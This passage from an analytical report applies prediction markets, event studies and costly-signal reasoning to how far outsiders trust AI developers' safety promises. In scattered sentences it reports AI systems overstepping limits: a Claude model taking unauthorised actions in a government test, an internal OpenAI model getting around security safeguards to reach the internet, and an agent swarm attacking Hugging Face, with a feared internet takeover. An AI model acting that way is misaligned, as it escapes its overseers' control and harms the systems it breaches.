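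A related Metaculus question, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), is slightly more informative. Its 58 forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that, before 2026, at least three developers would jointly commit to limiting their AI's capabilities. That is about four times the chance that forecasters on the other question gave to even one company pausing. The difference fits the view that it is easier for developers to promise restraint than to exercise it, although the two groups of forecasters were not identical and a joint promise need not call for an immediate pause.

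Manifold users also traded a contract on whether OpenAI would commit by 2026 to delaying a model's release if ARC Evals, the evaluator now called METR, thought it dangerous. This is close to the promise Developer A has made. The price was 28 per cent in one reading and 13 per cent in the other. These prices estimate the chance that OpenAI would make the promise, and don't measure whether traders expected the company to keep it.

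### Forty per cent in October 2026

By autumn 2026, pauses in AI training had become much easier to imagine. OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks that summer. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Two incidents prompted Anthropic's pause. In one, a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

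On 10 October, Polymarket posted on X that Anthropic had a 40 per cent chance of pausing AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reproduced the post and told investors that the figure was too high to ignore. It also described a pause as "considered fringe just months ago", although Anthropic had just paused for several weeks.

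Forty per cent in 21 days is a remarkably high figure. If a pause was equally likely on each remaining day, the daily chance was

1 − 0.6^(1/21) = 0.024,

or 2.4 per cent. At that rate, the chance of a pause within 90 days would be 89 per cent. Either traders expected something specific to happen in October, or the price was a poor guide to what people believed. The post gave no rules, trading volume or explanation, and a limited search found none of these, nor any record of how Polymarket settled the contract. The summer's pauses and Amodei's essay are plausible causes, but nobody can establish that from the price.

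The price is hard to interpret without the missing rules. If a halt to any part of training counted, a repeat of the summer's pause would have been enough for the market to resolve to yes. If Anthropic had to halt all its large training runs, as the old Metaculus question required, the same pause would probably not have counted, because the company had stopped only some of its training. A price of 40 per cent could be sensible under the first rule and far too high under the second.

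The delay Amodei disclosed on 30 November would almost certainly not have counted. Anthropic put off a training run it had planned for November, so the delay did not stop any training in October, and the announcement came a month after the deadline. With a December deadline, traders could have argued about whether starting a training run late counts as pausing. Those betting on "no" could have cited Amodei's statement that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", which Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

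The 40 per cent does not measure credibility under any of these readings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises a delay in only two situations, but the market would have paid out on a pause for any reason.

### Using more than one contract

An exchange could separate the chance that Developer A's promise is triggered from the chance that Developer A keeps it by listing two contracts. Contract T pays $1 if one of Developer A's models crosses the threshold before the evaluator has approved the safeguards. Contract D pays $1 if that happens, the promise is still in force and Developer A withholds the model as promised. If T costs 50 cents and D costs 28 cents, belief in compliance is 0.28 / 0.5 = 0.56.

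A third contract would show whether traders expected Developer A to rewrite the promise or break it. Contract R pays $1 if the trigger occurs while the promise is still in force, whatever Developer A then does. It would cost 40 cents on the forecasters' figures. Dividing the price of R by the price of T gives 0.8, the chance that the promise survives until the trigger. Dividing the price of D by the price of R gives 0.7, the chance that Developer A then honours it.

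D has to exclude pauses unrelated to the promise. Suppose Developer A also has a 0.1 chance of delaying a model for some other reason if the trigger never occurs. A contract on any delay would cost 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.33, and dividing by the price of T would give 0.66 instead of 0.56, because the contract would also pay out for delays the promise didn't cause.

Distortions in the prices carry over into the ratio. Some cancel out, but others grow:

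| Situation | Price of D | Price of T | D / T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger chance 0.5, accurate prices | 0.280 | 0.500 | 0.56 |
| Trigger chance 0.5, both prices 2 cents too high | 0.300 | 0.520 | 0.58 |
| Trigger chance 0.5, a dollar worth 1.5 times as much if Developer A delays | 0.368 | 0.561 | 0.66 |
| Trigger chance 0.05, accurate prices | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.56 |
| Trigger chance 0.05, both prices 2 cents too high | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.69 |

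Overpricing of unlikely events has little effect when the trigger has an even chance of occurring, but it makes Developer A look far more trustworthy when the trigger is unlikely. Demand for insurance against a delay inflates the ratio in both cases.

An exchange could avoid the division with a contract that cancels itself. Traders would bet on whether Developer A would comply, and get their money back if no trigger occurred. Someone who buys at price c gains 1 − c if Developer A complies and loses c if it doesn't, so their expected gain is

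chance of trigger × (belief in compliance − c).

The expected gain is zero when the price, c, equals the trader's belief in compliance, so a belief of 0.56 should produce a price of 56 cents. If the chance of the trigger is 0.5, a trader who believes 0.7 expects to gain 0.5 × 0.14, or 7 cents, by buying at that price. If the chance is 0.05, the expected gain falls to 0.7 cents, while leaving 56 cents in the market for a year costs 2.2 cents in lost interest at 4 per cent. The trader would do better to stay out, even though they think the price is badly wrong. A market therefore has the same difficulty with unlikely triggers as a panel that pays for accuracy.

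### Conditional prices and their causes

Belief in compliance is a conditional probability, so the ratio of D to T is the right measure of it. Comparing conditional prices to decide what to do is a mistake.

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that requires outside evaluation, and an exchange lists contracts on whether Developer A will keep its promise if the law passes and if it doesn't. All probabilities here assume that the trigger occurs. There is a 0.5 chance of a serious AI accident before the legislature decides. After an accident, the law passes with probability 0.8, and Developer A, frightened by the accident, keeps its promise with probability 0.8. Without an accident, the law passes with probability 0.2 and Developer A keeps its promise with probability 0.32. The law itself has no effect on Developer A's behavior.

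Traders who know this would still price compliance at

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.70

if the law passes, because its passage usually means that there has been an accident. If it doesn't pass, they would price compliance at

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.42.

Overall belief is still 0.56. A legislator who saw 0.70 and 0.42 might conclude that the law would raise compliance by 28 percentage points, even though it would have no effect.

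Separate contracts for each combination of accident and law would expose the mistake, since the law would make no difference with or without an accident. But this splits a small number of traders among four contracts, and it works only if the organiser thinks of the accident in advance. Choosing at random whether to adopt the law would also work, because an accident could no longer influence the choice, but few legislatures would agree to that.

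### People who already know the answer

Some people can trade on knowledge that outsiders lack. Anthropic's summer pause, for example, lasted several weeks and became public only at the turn of September. Until then, its staff knew about the pause while outsiders could only guess.

Government officials can have inside information too. In June 2026, after the US authorities had shut off access to Anthropic models, Polymarket listed a contract on when one of them, Claude Fable 5, would return for US customers. The contract's rules relied mainly on official information from Anthropic (Polymarket Explorer, *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?*, 2026). An employee or official who knew the date could have bought shortly before the announcement, and outsiders would have struggled to tell the resulting price jump from a reaction to a rumour. A sudden price move shortly before news is grounds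 for suspicion, but it doesn't show who traded or what they knew.

Informed traders can make a prediction market less useful for measuring credibility, which concerns what outsiders believe. Some defenders of these markets welcome such traders because they make prices more accurate, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict what Developer A will do. But suppose outsiders put belief in compliance at 0.56, and an employee who knows that management has decided to release the model anyway sells until the ratio falls to 0.2. The new figure is a better forecast, but it doesn't show what regulators or customers thought before the trade. These outsiders may then lower their estimates because they have seen the price, which makes their earlier beliefs even harder to reconstruct.

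Insiders can also affect the outcome. A manager who holds contracts that pay out if there is a delay has a reason to argue for one. Ordinary traders may stay away if they expect to lose to people who know more, which leaves the market thinner. An exchange could bar staff of the developer and the evaluator from trading, but friends and relatives would be hard to police. Researchers could at least publish a panel's estimate next to the price, because insiders can't move a panel by betting heavily.

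### Manipulation and disputed outcomes

Developer A might try to improve its reputation by buying D contracts. Pushing the price from 28 to 45 cents would raise the apparent belief in its compliance to 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. Anyone who still thought D was worth 28 cents could then sell to the company at 45 cents and expect to gain 17 cents per contract. A manipulated market can still be accurate because the chance to profit from the manipulator attracts better-informed traders. Diercks and colleagues cite work by Hanson and Oprea (2009) showing that prediction markets can give reliable forecasts even when someone tries to manipulate them.

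The defence depends on how much money others are ready to trade. If they will sell the company a million contracts at 45 cents, it should expect to lose $170,000. If they will sell it only 10,000, it should expect to lose $1,700, which is less than many companies would pay for a press release. Real contracts can attract little trading. Orrery's *The market moved* listed a Polymarket contract on the US government removing public access to another Anthropic model in 2026, priced at 31 cents after only $10,400 of trading.

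Because the measure uses two contracts, Developer A could also raise the ratio to 0.7 without trading D, by selling T until its price fell to 40 cents. Researchers could make either tactic more expensive by averaging prices over a month and ignoring any month with too little trading.

Disagreements over who has won are harder to resolve through trading. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a contract that would pay out if Iran's Supreme Leader was prevented from fulfilling his duties, and asks whether missing a meeting because he was stuck in a lift would count. On Kalshi a member of staff decides such cases, while Polymarket has a much more complicated procedure. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* notes that when rules are broad or don't address a point, someone who proposes an outcome without knowing the source well can cause an avoidable dispute, for instance by treating preliminary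 data as final.

Even the Fable 5 contract's rules differed from its title, which referred to US customers. The rules would accept a restoration that excluded some people by nationality, inside or outside the country. A model's name on Anthropic's website would not count unless the public could use the model. Such details make a contract easier to settle, but its price may then reflect the probability of a different event from the one in its title.

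The possibility of a wrong ruling does most harm to the price of an unlikely event. Suppose traders think that the judge will get the answer wrong 5 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right. An event with a true probability of 0.56 would be priced at

0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.05 = 0.55,

which is hardly different. An event with a true probability of 0.025 would be priced at

0.025 × 0.95 + 0.975 × 0.05 = 0.07,

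almost three times too high. The settlement rules in the draft questions about Developer A would reduce this error, but an exchange would also have to state in advance what happens if neither the company nor the evaluator makes a statement.

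## How beliefs move when a developer makes an announcement

A contract price shows what traders believe on a given day but not why. If the price jumps minutes after Developer A makes a statement, the statement is the likely cause. Economists use this reasoning in event studies, which measure how far prices or forecasts move in a short window around a piece of news.

### How an event study works

Suppose economists expect the US government to report that prices rose by 0.3 per cent last month, and it reports 0.5 per cent. The surprise is 0.2 percentage points. Only the surprise should move bond prices, because traders had already acted on the 0.3 they expected. A researcher compares the price just before the release with the price just after, repeats this for many releases, and estimates

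change in price = α + β × surprise + error.

The slope β is how much the price moves per unit of surprise. The method assumes that nothing else moved the price during the window, which is usually reasonable for half an hour but rarely for a week. However, a very short window can miss part of the reaction if people need time to understand the news. Fees, interest and risk premia distort the level of a price, but they seldom change much within an hour, so they have little effect on the measured change.

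Often no one has published a forecast of what a central bank or an AI developer will say, so researchers treat the price change after the statement as the surprise.

### Inflation news and presidential tweets

In *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010) used this method to test whether investors trusted central banks in the long run. They took the yields on bonds of different lengths and worked out the interest rate investors were demanding for a single year about a decade away, for both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds. The difference between the two rates is inflation compensation, the extra return investors want for bearing inflation in that year.

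This month's employment figures contain almost no information about inflation ten years from now, unless investors think the central bank will let a short-run change persist. If expectations are anchored, β should therefore be close to zero. In the United States, which had no official inflation target at the time, long-run compensation reacted strongly to economic news. In Britain it reacted before 1997 but not after the Bank of England gained independence that year. Evidence from Sweden, which also had a target, supported the view that targets help anchor expectations.

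Britain announced an inflation target in 1992, but inflation compensation stopped reacting to news only after elected politicians gave up control of interest rates in 1997. Publishing a number therefore does not seem to have been enough to make the target credible. The comparison can't isolate the effect of giving up control, because much else changed in those years and inflation compensation includes a risk premium. Still, a developer that publishes a threshold but keeps the final decision for itself looks more like Britain before 1997 than after.

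Researchers could apply the same test to Developer A by checking whether the price of a contract on its conduct three years from now moves when a rival releases a model today. Rivals release models often, so within a year or two there would be enough releases to estimate how strongly the price responds.

Event studies can also measure whether outsiders think an institution that has made a promise will give in to pressure. During his first term, President Donald Trump repeatedly criticised the Federal Reserve on Twitter and called for lower interest rates. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2019) compared interest-rate futures just before and just after each tweet. The average tweet lowered the expected rate by about 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), with larger effects on rates further ahead. Together the tweets lowered it by roughly 10 basis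 points, equivalent to a 40 per cent chance of one extra quarter-point cut.

Traders who thought the Federal Reserve was immune to pressure would have had no reason to react. The total effect is less certain than the average effect because it assumes that each small effect lasted, which data from a short window cannot confirm.

### The "supply chain risk" designation

AI developers face pressure from governments too. In late February 2026, during a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given to an American firm. Anthropic was still privately owned, but Astral Codex Ten found two markets that tracked its value. One, on the trading site Ventuals, followed the company's expected valuation at its stock market debut. The other, on Polymarket, was on whether Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion in 2026.

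| Market | Before | Low point | A few days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventuals: expected valuation | $550 billion | $475 billion | $550 billion |
| Polymarket: chance of $500 billion or more | 90% | 76% | 83% |

With a one-day window, a researcher would estimate that the designation reduced Anthropic's expected value by about 14 per cent. With a window of several days, the loss on Ventuals is zero, while Polymarket recovered only half of its fall. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the designation had no effect. But the longer window also contained other news. Anthropic explained that the designation covered only work on military contracts, and the United States began bombing Iran. A window that started a few days earlier would also have included version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy.

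An unchanged valuation can result from large effects that cancel out. Traders put the chance of the designation surviving in court at 28 per cent. If survival would have reduced Anthropic's value by 20 per cent, a gain of about 8 per cent in the other 72 per cent of cases would have offset that loss on average. A gain is plausible, because Anthropic's app rose from 120th place in Apple's store in January to first that weekend.

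None of these prices measured belief in Anthropic's promises. The valuation could have risen because traders became certain that the company would never accept the Pentagon's terms, or because they became certain that it soon would. A contract on whether Anthropic would accept the terms by a given date would have been the counterpart of the futures in the tweet study.

### Promises, forecasts and information

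An announcement that clearly moved a price may have done so for reasons unrelated to trust. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of statement about future policy. In Odyssean guidance, named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast, a central bank binds itself to a course it may later want to abandon. In Delphic guidance, named after the oracle, it only forecasts the economy and its own likely response.

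After the Federal Reserve's 2011 statement about near-zero rates, investors might have concluded that the bank would hold rates down even if the economy recovered. They might also have concluded that the bank expected no recovery, which would be a pessimistic forecast rather than a commitment. Either conclusion would lower the interest rate they expected.

Campbell and colleagues found signs that people learn about the economy from the bank's statements. After an unexpected signal of higher rates, private forecasters tended to lower their unemployment forecasts, although higher rates should raise unemployment. Nakamura and Steinsson (2018), in *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, measured surprises in a 30-minute window around Federal Reserve announcements and found that forecasters also responded to surprise tightening by expecting faster growth. They called this an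 information effect, in which forecasters assume the bank has seen something encouraging. In their model, such beliefs account for about two-thirds of the response of real interest rates to an announcement.

*An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (Bauer and Swanson, 2023) argued that forecasters were learning little from the Federal Reserve's announcements. Suppose a strong jobs report comes out a week before a Fed meeting. The report leads the Fed to raise rates by more than traders expected, and it also leads forecasters to raise their growth forecasts. A monthly survey will show higher growth forecasts alongside the unexpectedly large rate increase, even if nobody learned anything from the announcement.

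When Bauer and Swanson added the earlier news to the regressions, little evidence of an information effect remained. They also asked the forecasters how they responded to Federal Reserve announcements, and the answers also gave little sign of one. The dispute matters more for AI than for central banking, because a central bank works mostly from public statistics, while a developer knows things about its unreleased models that outsiders can't check. An information effect is therefore more plausible when a developer makes an announcement, even if Bauer and Swanson are right about the Federal Reserve.

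### Developer A makes an announcement

Suppose Developer A says: "Our next model may cross the threshold this year. If it does, we will withhold it until the evaluator approves our safeguards." The first sentence is a forecast and the second repeats the promise. Within an hour, the price of the contract on a delay required by the promise rises from 28 to 33 cents.

Whether this reflects more trust depends on the trigger contract.

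| | Before | After, if only trust changed | After, if the trigger looks likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay contract | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Trigger contract | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Belief in compliance | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

If the trigger contract stays at 50 cents, belief in compliance rises to 0.33 / 0.50 = 0.66, so traders trust the promise more. If the trigger contract rises to 60 cents, belief is 0.33 / 0.60 = 0.55. In that case, traders think a delay is more likely because they think a dangerous model is more likely, and their trust in Developer A has hardly moved. The change from 0.56 to 0.55 is too small to interpret, since an error of one cent in each price could put the true figure between 0.52 and 0.58. The delay contract rises five cents in both cases, so its price alone can't distinguish them.

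We could learn more from a contract on the trigger occurring while the promise is still in force. Suppose its price rises from 40 cents before the announcement to 45 cents after, while the trigger contract stays at 50 cents. Traders now give the promise a 0.90 chance of surviving until the trigger, up from 0.80, and Developer A a 0.73 chance of then honouring it, up from 0.70. If this contract instead stays at 40 cents, the chance of survival is still 0.80 and the chance of honouring has risen from 0.70 to 0.83. The first pattern would make sense if the board had just given up its power to amend the promise.

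Leaks shrink the measured effect. Suppose traders had thought the announcement 60 per cent likely, and would have priced the delay contract at 20.5 cents if Developer A had stayed silent. The price beforehand was then

0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.205 = 0.28.

The announcement moved the price by 5 cents, but the full difference between making the announcement and staying silent was 12.5 cents. An event study measures only the part of that difference that traders hadn't foreseen.

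Bauer and Swanson's objection also applies here. Suppose the evaluator warns on Tuesday that models are nearing the threshold, the trigger contract rises to 60 cents, and Developer A makes its announcement on Wednesday. Prices from Wednesday morning would show that the contract had risen before the announcement. A monthly panel would show only that forecasters thought the trigger more likely after the announcement than before, and a careless reader would wrongly conclude that the announcement had revealed the danger.

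### Amodei's September essay

Amodei's September 2026 essay mixed alarming forecasts with one promise. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

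Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it followed its safety practices and report incidents. It made this commitment on its own, but the essay's two other steps, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments, depended on others. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training.

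Someone who believed the forecasts would have thought almost every safety promise in the industry more likely to be triggered. That alone could have raised the price of a contract on a pause, even if traders thought no better of Anthropic than before. But much of the alarming news was already public. METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, so Amodei and the traders may have been reacting to the same events.

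An event study of the essay would have little data. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading, and Polymarket's 40 per cent price for a pause dates from 10 October. A panel of forecasters would have suited the evaluator promise better, because the promise was specific and Anthropic could fulfil it quickly. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company agreed in October to an outside assessment by METR. Researchers could therefore have scored a probability given in September before the end of the year.

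### The delay of 30 November

Anthropic's shares were publicly traded by the time Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. The essay described steps the company had already taken and others it said it would take.

| Measure | Position on 30 November | What outsiders could still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first stage of training, for the next model | Delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January | Whether Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress falls short |
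| Use of new frontier models for capabilities research | A 14-day wait after training, adopted as an experiment | Whether the wait will last, and which models will count |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused | When and on what grounds it will resume |
| Staff | Dozens moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow | Whether the remaining moves will happen |

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day anyway, closing at $106.45.

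A delay in a company's next product should, other things equal, lower its value. The rise resembles the puzzle in monetary economics, where forecasters expected faster growth after a surprise increase in interest rates. An information effect could explain the rise. Investors might have inferred from the delay that Anthropic was far enough ahead to wait. They might also have thought the delay made an accident or harsh regulation less likely.

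But the timing doesn't fit well with a simple reaction to the essay. The essay came out before the market opened, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, put the gain at the opening at roughly 7 per cent. More than half of the day's rise therefore came later, when the delay was already public. The opening gain is also hard to attribute to the essay, because it covers all the news since trading closed on Friday. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, though Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown.

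Other factors may also have lifted the shares that Monday. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a market report on a Chinese financial site, linked the morning's gains to rumours that Anthropic's recurring revenue in November had beaten expectations. An analyst expected it to grow by about 10 per cent from $81 billion a year at the end of October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite index gained 1.45 per cent. Subtracting that from Anthropic's 15.86 per cent rise leaves 14.4 per cent to explain.

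Researchers would normally compare such a move with the share's usual daily swings. Anthropic had been listed only since 19 November, so there were six earlier trading days for comparison. On the last of them, before the announcement, the shares rose 11 per cent.

The delay may not have been news. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported, on the day the shares began trading, that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model, to protect the model from theft. This was probably the same delay. If so, careful investors had known about it for at least eleven days by 30 November, and the new information that day was the dates, the 14-day wait and Amodei's proposals for legislation.

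Even with cleaner data, a rise in the share price would not show whether investors believed Anthropic's safety promises. Those who were sure it would keep them might buy because they expected fewer disasters, and those who were sure it would drop them under pressure might buy because they expected the delay to cost the company little.

### How people reacted

Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought that Amodei was more worried about how fast AI advances, and OpenAI about how much smarter than people AI should be allowed to become. OpenAI's proposed limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. The statement proposed shared standards and gave forecasters no date or threshold by which to judge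 OpenAI.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic presented its own delay as voluntary. If both accounts are right, Anthropic's delay is better evidence of willingness to hold back when nothing has gone wrong.

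Critics thought Anthropic had offered far too little. The Straits Times pointed out that Anthropic's 14-day wait was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended for the whole industry. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that six more generations of models would put AI beyond human control and that no progress would happen during the waits. Even under those assumptions, the promise would delay the loss of control by only 6 × 14 = 84 days.

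Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was more positive about the waiting period. The group estimated that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. It estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue while the training run waited. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

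These estimates concern how much good the measures would do, not whether Anthropic will carry them out. A critic can be certain that Anthropic will keep its 14-day promise and still think the promise is nearly worthless. None of these writers estimated the probability of Anthropic keeping a particular promise both before and after the essay, so their reactions cannot show whether its credibility rose or fell.

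### Costly signals

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one asked whether Anthropic might have just finished training other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was making several sacrifices at once, including moving researchers out of capabilities work. They disagreed about whether the delay was a costly signal, an action that a developer with no intention of keeping its promises would lose too much by imitating.

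Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this idea from international relations to AI. They described four ways to make a signal costly:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or politically damaging to break.
- Sunk costs are costs the sender bears from the start and can't recover.
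- Instalment costs are ones the sender commits to keep paying in the future.
- Reducible costs fall on the sender at the start, but it can offset them over time.

One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude. They thought this had made the company's commitment to safety more credible because it risked future revenue. The November 2026 pause in general release imposes the same kind of cost, since Anthropic forgoes sales while it lasts. The 14-day wait mostly constrains what the company can do later, and only weakly, because Anthropic called it an experiment.

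An action already taken does not depend on a future trigger, and it carries none of the risk of later revision that makes promises less believable. But it is useful only if it helps predict what the developer will do next time. As in Barro's model of reputation, that depends on how likely a developer only pretending to be committed would have been to take the same action.

Suppose forecasters think there is a 0.5 chance that Developer A is committed, meaning that it will honour any promise still in force. They think an uncommitted developer would honour one with probability 0.4. Together these give the familiar figure of 0.7:

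0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

Developer A then either repeats its promise in a press release or delays a training run by six weeks. Forecasters update by Bayes' rule and still give the promise a 0.8 chance of lasting until the trigger.

| Signal | Chance a committed developer sends it | Chance an uncommitted one does | Probability that Developer A is committed | Belief in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
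| None | – | – | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Press release | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Expensive delay | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Delay that cost little | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

An expensive delay raises belief in compliance by 14 percentage points, while a delay that fitted the company's schedule anyway raises it by two points, hardly more than a press release does.

Anthropic's delay probably falls somewhere between these cases. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The disclosure in the prospectus also adds some credibility, because investors can sue over false statements there. But if investors pushed up the shares because of the delay, that gain may have offset what Anthropic lost by waiting, and an uncommitted developer would have had a reason to copy it. The price evidence is too weak to settle this.

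Outsiders also see only the choices that a company makes public. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses something in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes forced its choices in ways that are not obvious. Evaluators inside the company could check part of this, starting with whether it had planned to begin the training run in November.

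## Checking beliefs against what developers did

Surveys, prices and event studies measure what outsiders believe about a developer, so they can't show whether outsiders trust it too much or too little. To check whether forecasters were right to put the probability of Developer A's compliance at 0.56, researchers have to record what Developer A and many similar companies went on to do.

### How economists check expectations

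Economists start with the forecast error, which is actual minus expected inflation. Suppose forecasters expect 2 per cent a year because that is the target, and inflation is 3 per cent for five years in a row. The average error is one percentage point, and the bank had more credibility than it deserved. If forecasters expect 4 per cent and the bank delivers 2, their distrust was mistaken and, by Barro's reasoning, it also reduced output.

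Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so researchers also estimate

inflation = a + b × (expected inflation) + error.

If a is 0 and b is 1, forecasts were right on average whether they were high or low. If b is below 1, forecasters overreacted, and inflation varied less than they expected.

Long-run forecasts provide less evidence than they seem to. A quarterly survey of expected inflation over the next five years collects 80 rounds of forecasts in 20 years, but those years contain only four five-year periods that don't overlap.

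Distrust can also look mistaken for years before events justify it. Mexico fixed the peso at 12.5 to the dollar in 1954, yet in the early 1970s peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, which suggests that investors feared a devaluation. They seemed wrong until August 1976, when Mexico abandoned the fixed rate. Economists use the term "peso problem" for the way beliefs about a rare event look biased in any period when the event doesn't happen.

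Statistical offices publish inflation figures independently of the central bank, but no equivalent office reports whether AI developers kept their promises, so researchers have had to build that record themselves.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three co-authors, examines what all 16 companies did to meet them. The commitments set no standard for success, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt of the commitments. They split the pledge to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) into three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it.

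Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each of the 480 decisions. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76 per cent, and the whole team then discussed the rest. Since careful scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of these yes-or-no questions, a single judge of Developer A's promise could easily get it wrong.

OpenAI came top with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent. The mean was 53.3 per cent. Results also varied widely between commitments:

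| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 10 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% | 6 |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |

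The paper is inconsistent about the figures in the first row. Its abstract gives an average of 17 per cent, with 11 companies at zero. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, because the detailed table gives it full marks while the text lists it among the companies at zero.

The high score in the last row is misleading for a different reason. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they had no content to mark, but the researchers gave them full scores anyway. This is like counting Developer A's promise as kept in a year when no model crossed the threshold. The eight companies that did make audio or image models averaged 83.9 per cent.

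All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, as promised, but Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had commercial reasons to do so. The reporting is therefore weak evidence of commitment, by the logic of Barro's model.

The scores' main limit is that they cover only what companies chose to publish by the end of 2024. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have had excellent security and still scored zero because it chose not to describe it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4 per cent and the other ten companies 40.7, but some of that gap may reflect how much each group publishes. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct undermined those steps. Meta got the point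 for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting abuse images.

Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons misuse had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Before then, nobody relying on Anthropic's public documents could have counted this, whether or not it broke a promise. A compliance record therefore has to allow for corrections, as official statistics do.

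The mean of 53.3 per cent is also not comparable with the forecasters' 0.56. The mean is the share of indicators for which companies published evidence, and many of those are easy to satisfy. The forecasters' figure is the probability of keeping one expensive promise after its trigger. A company could satisfy 29 indicators and fail the only one that ever required it to delay a product.

### Expert grades and the Seoul commitments

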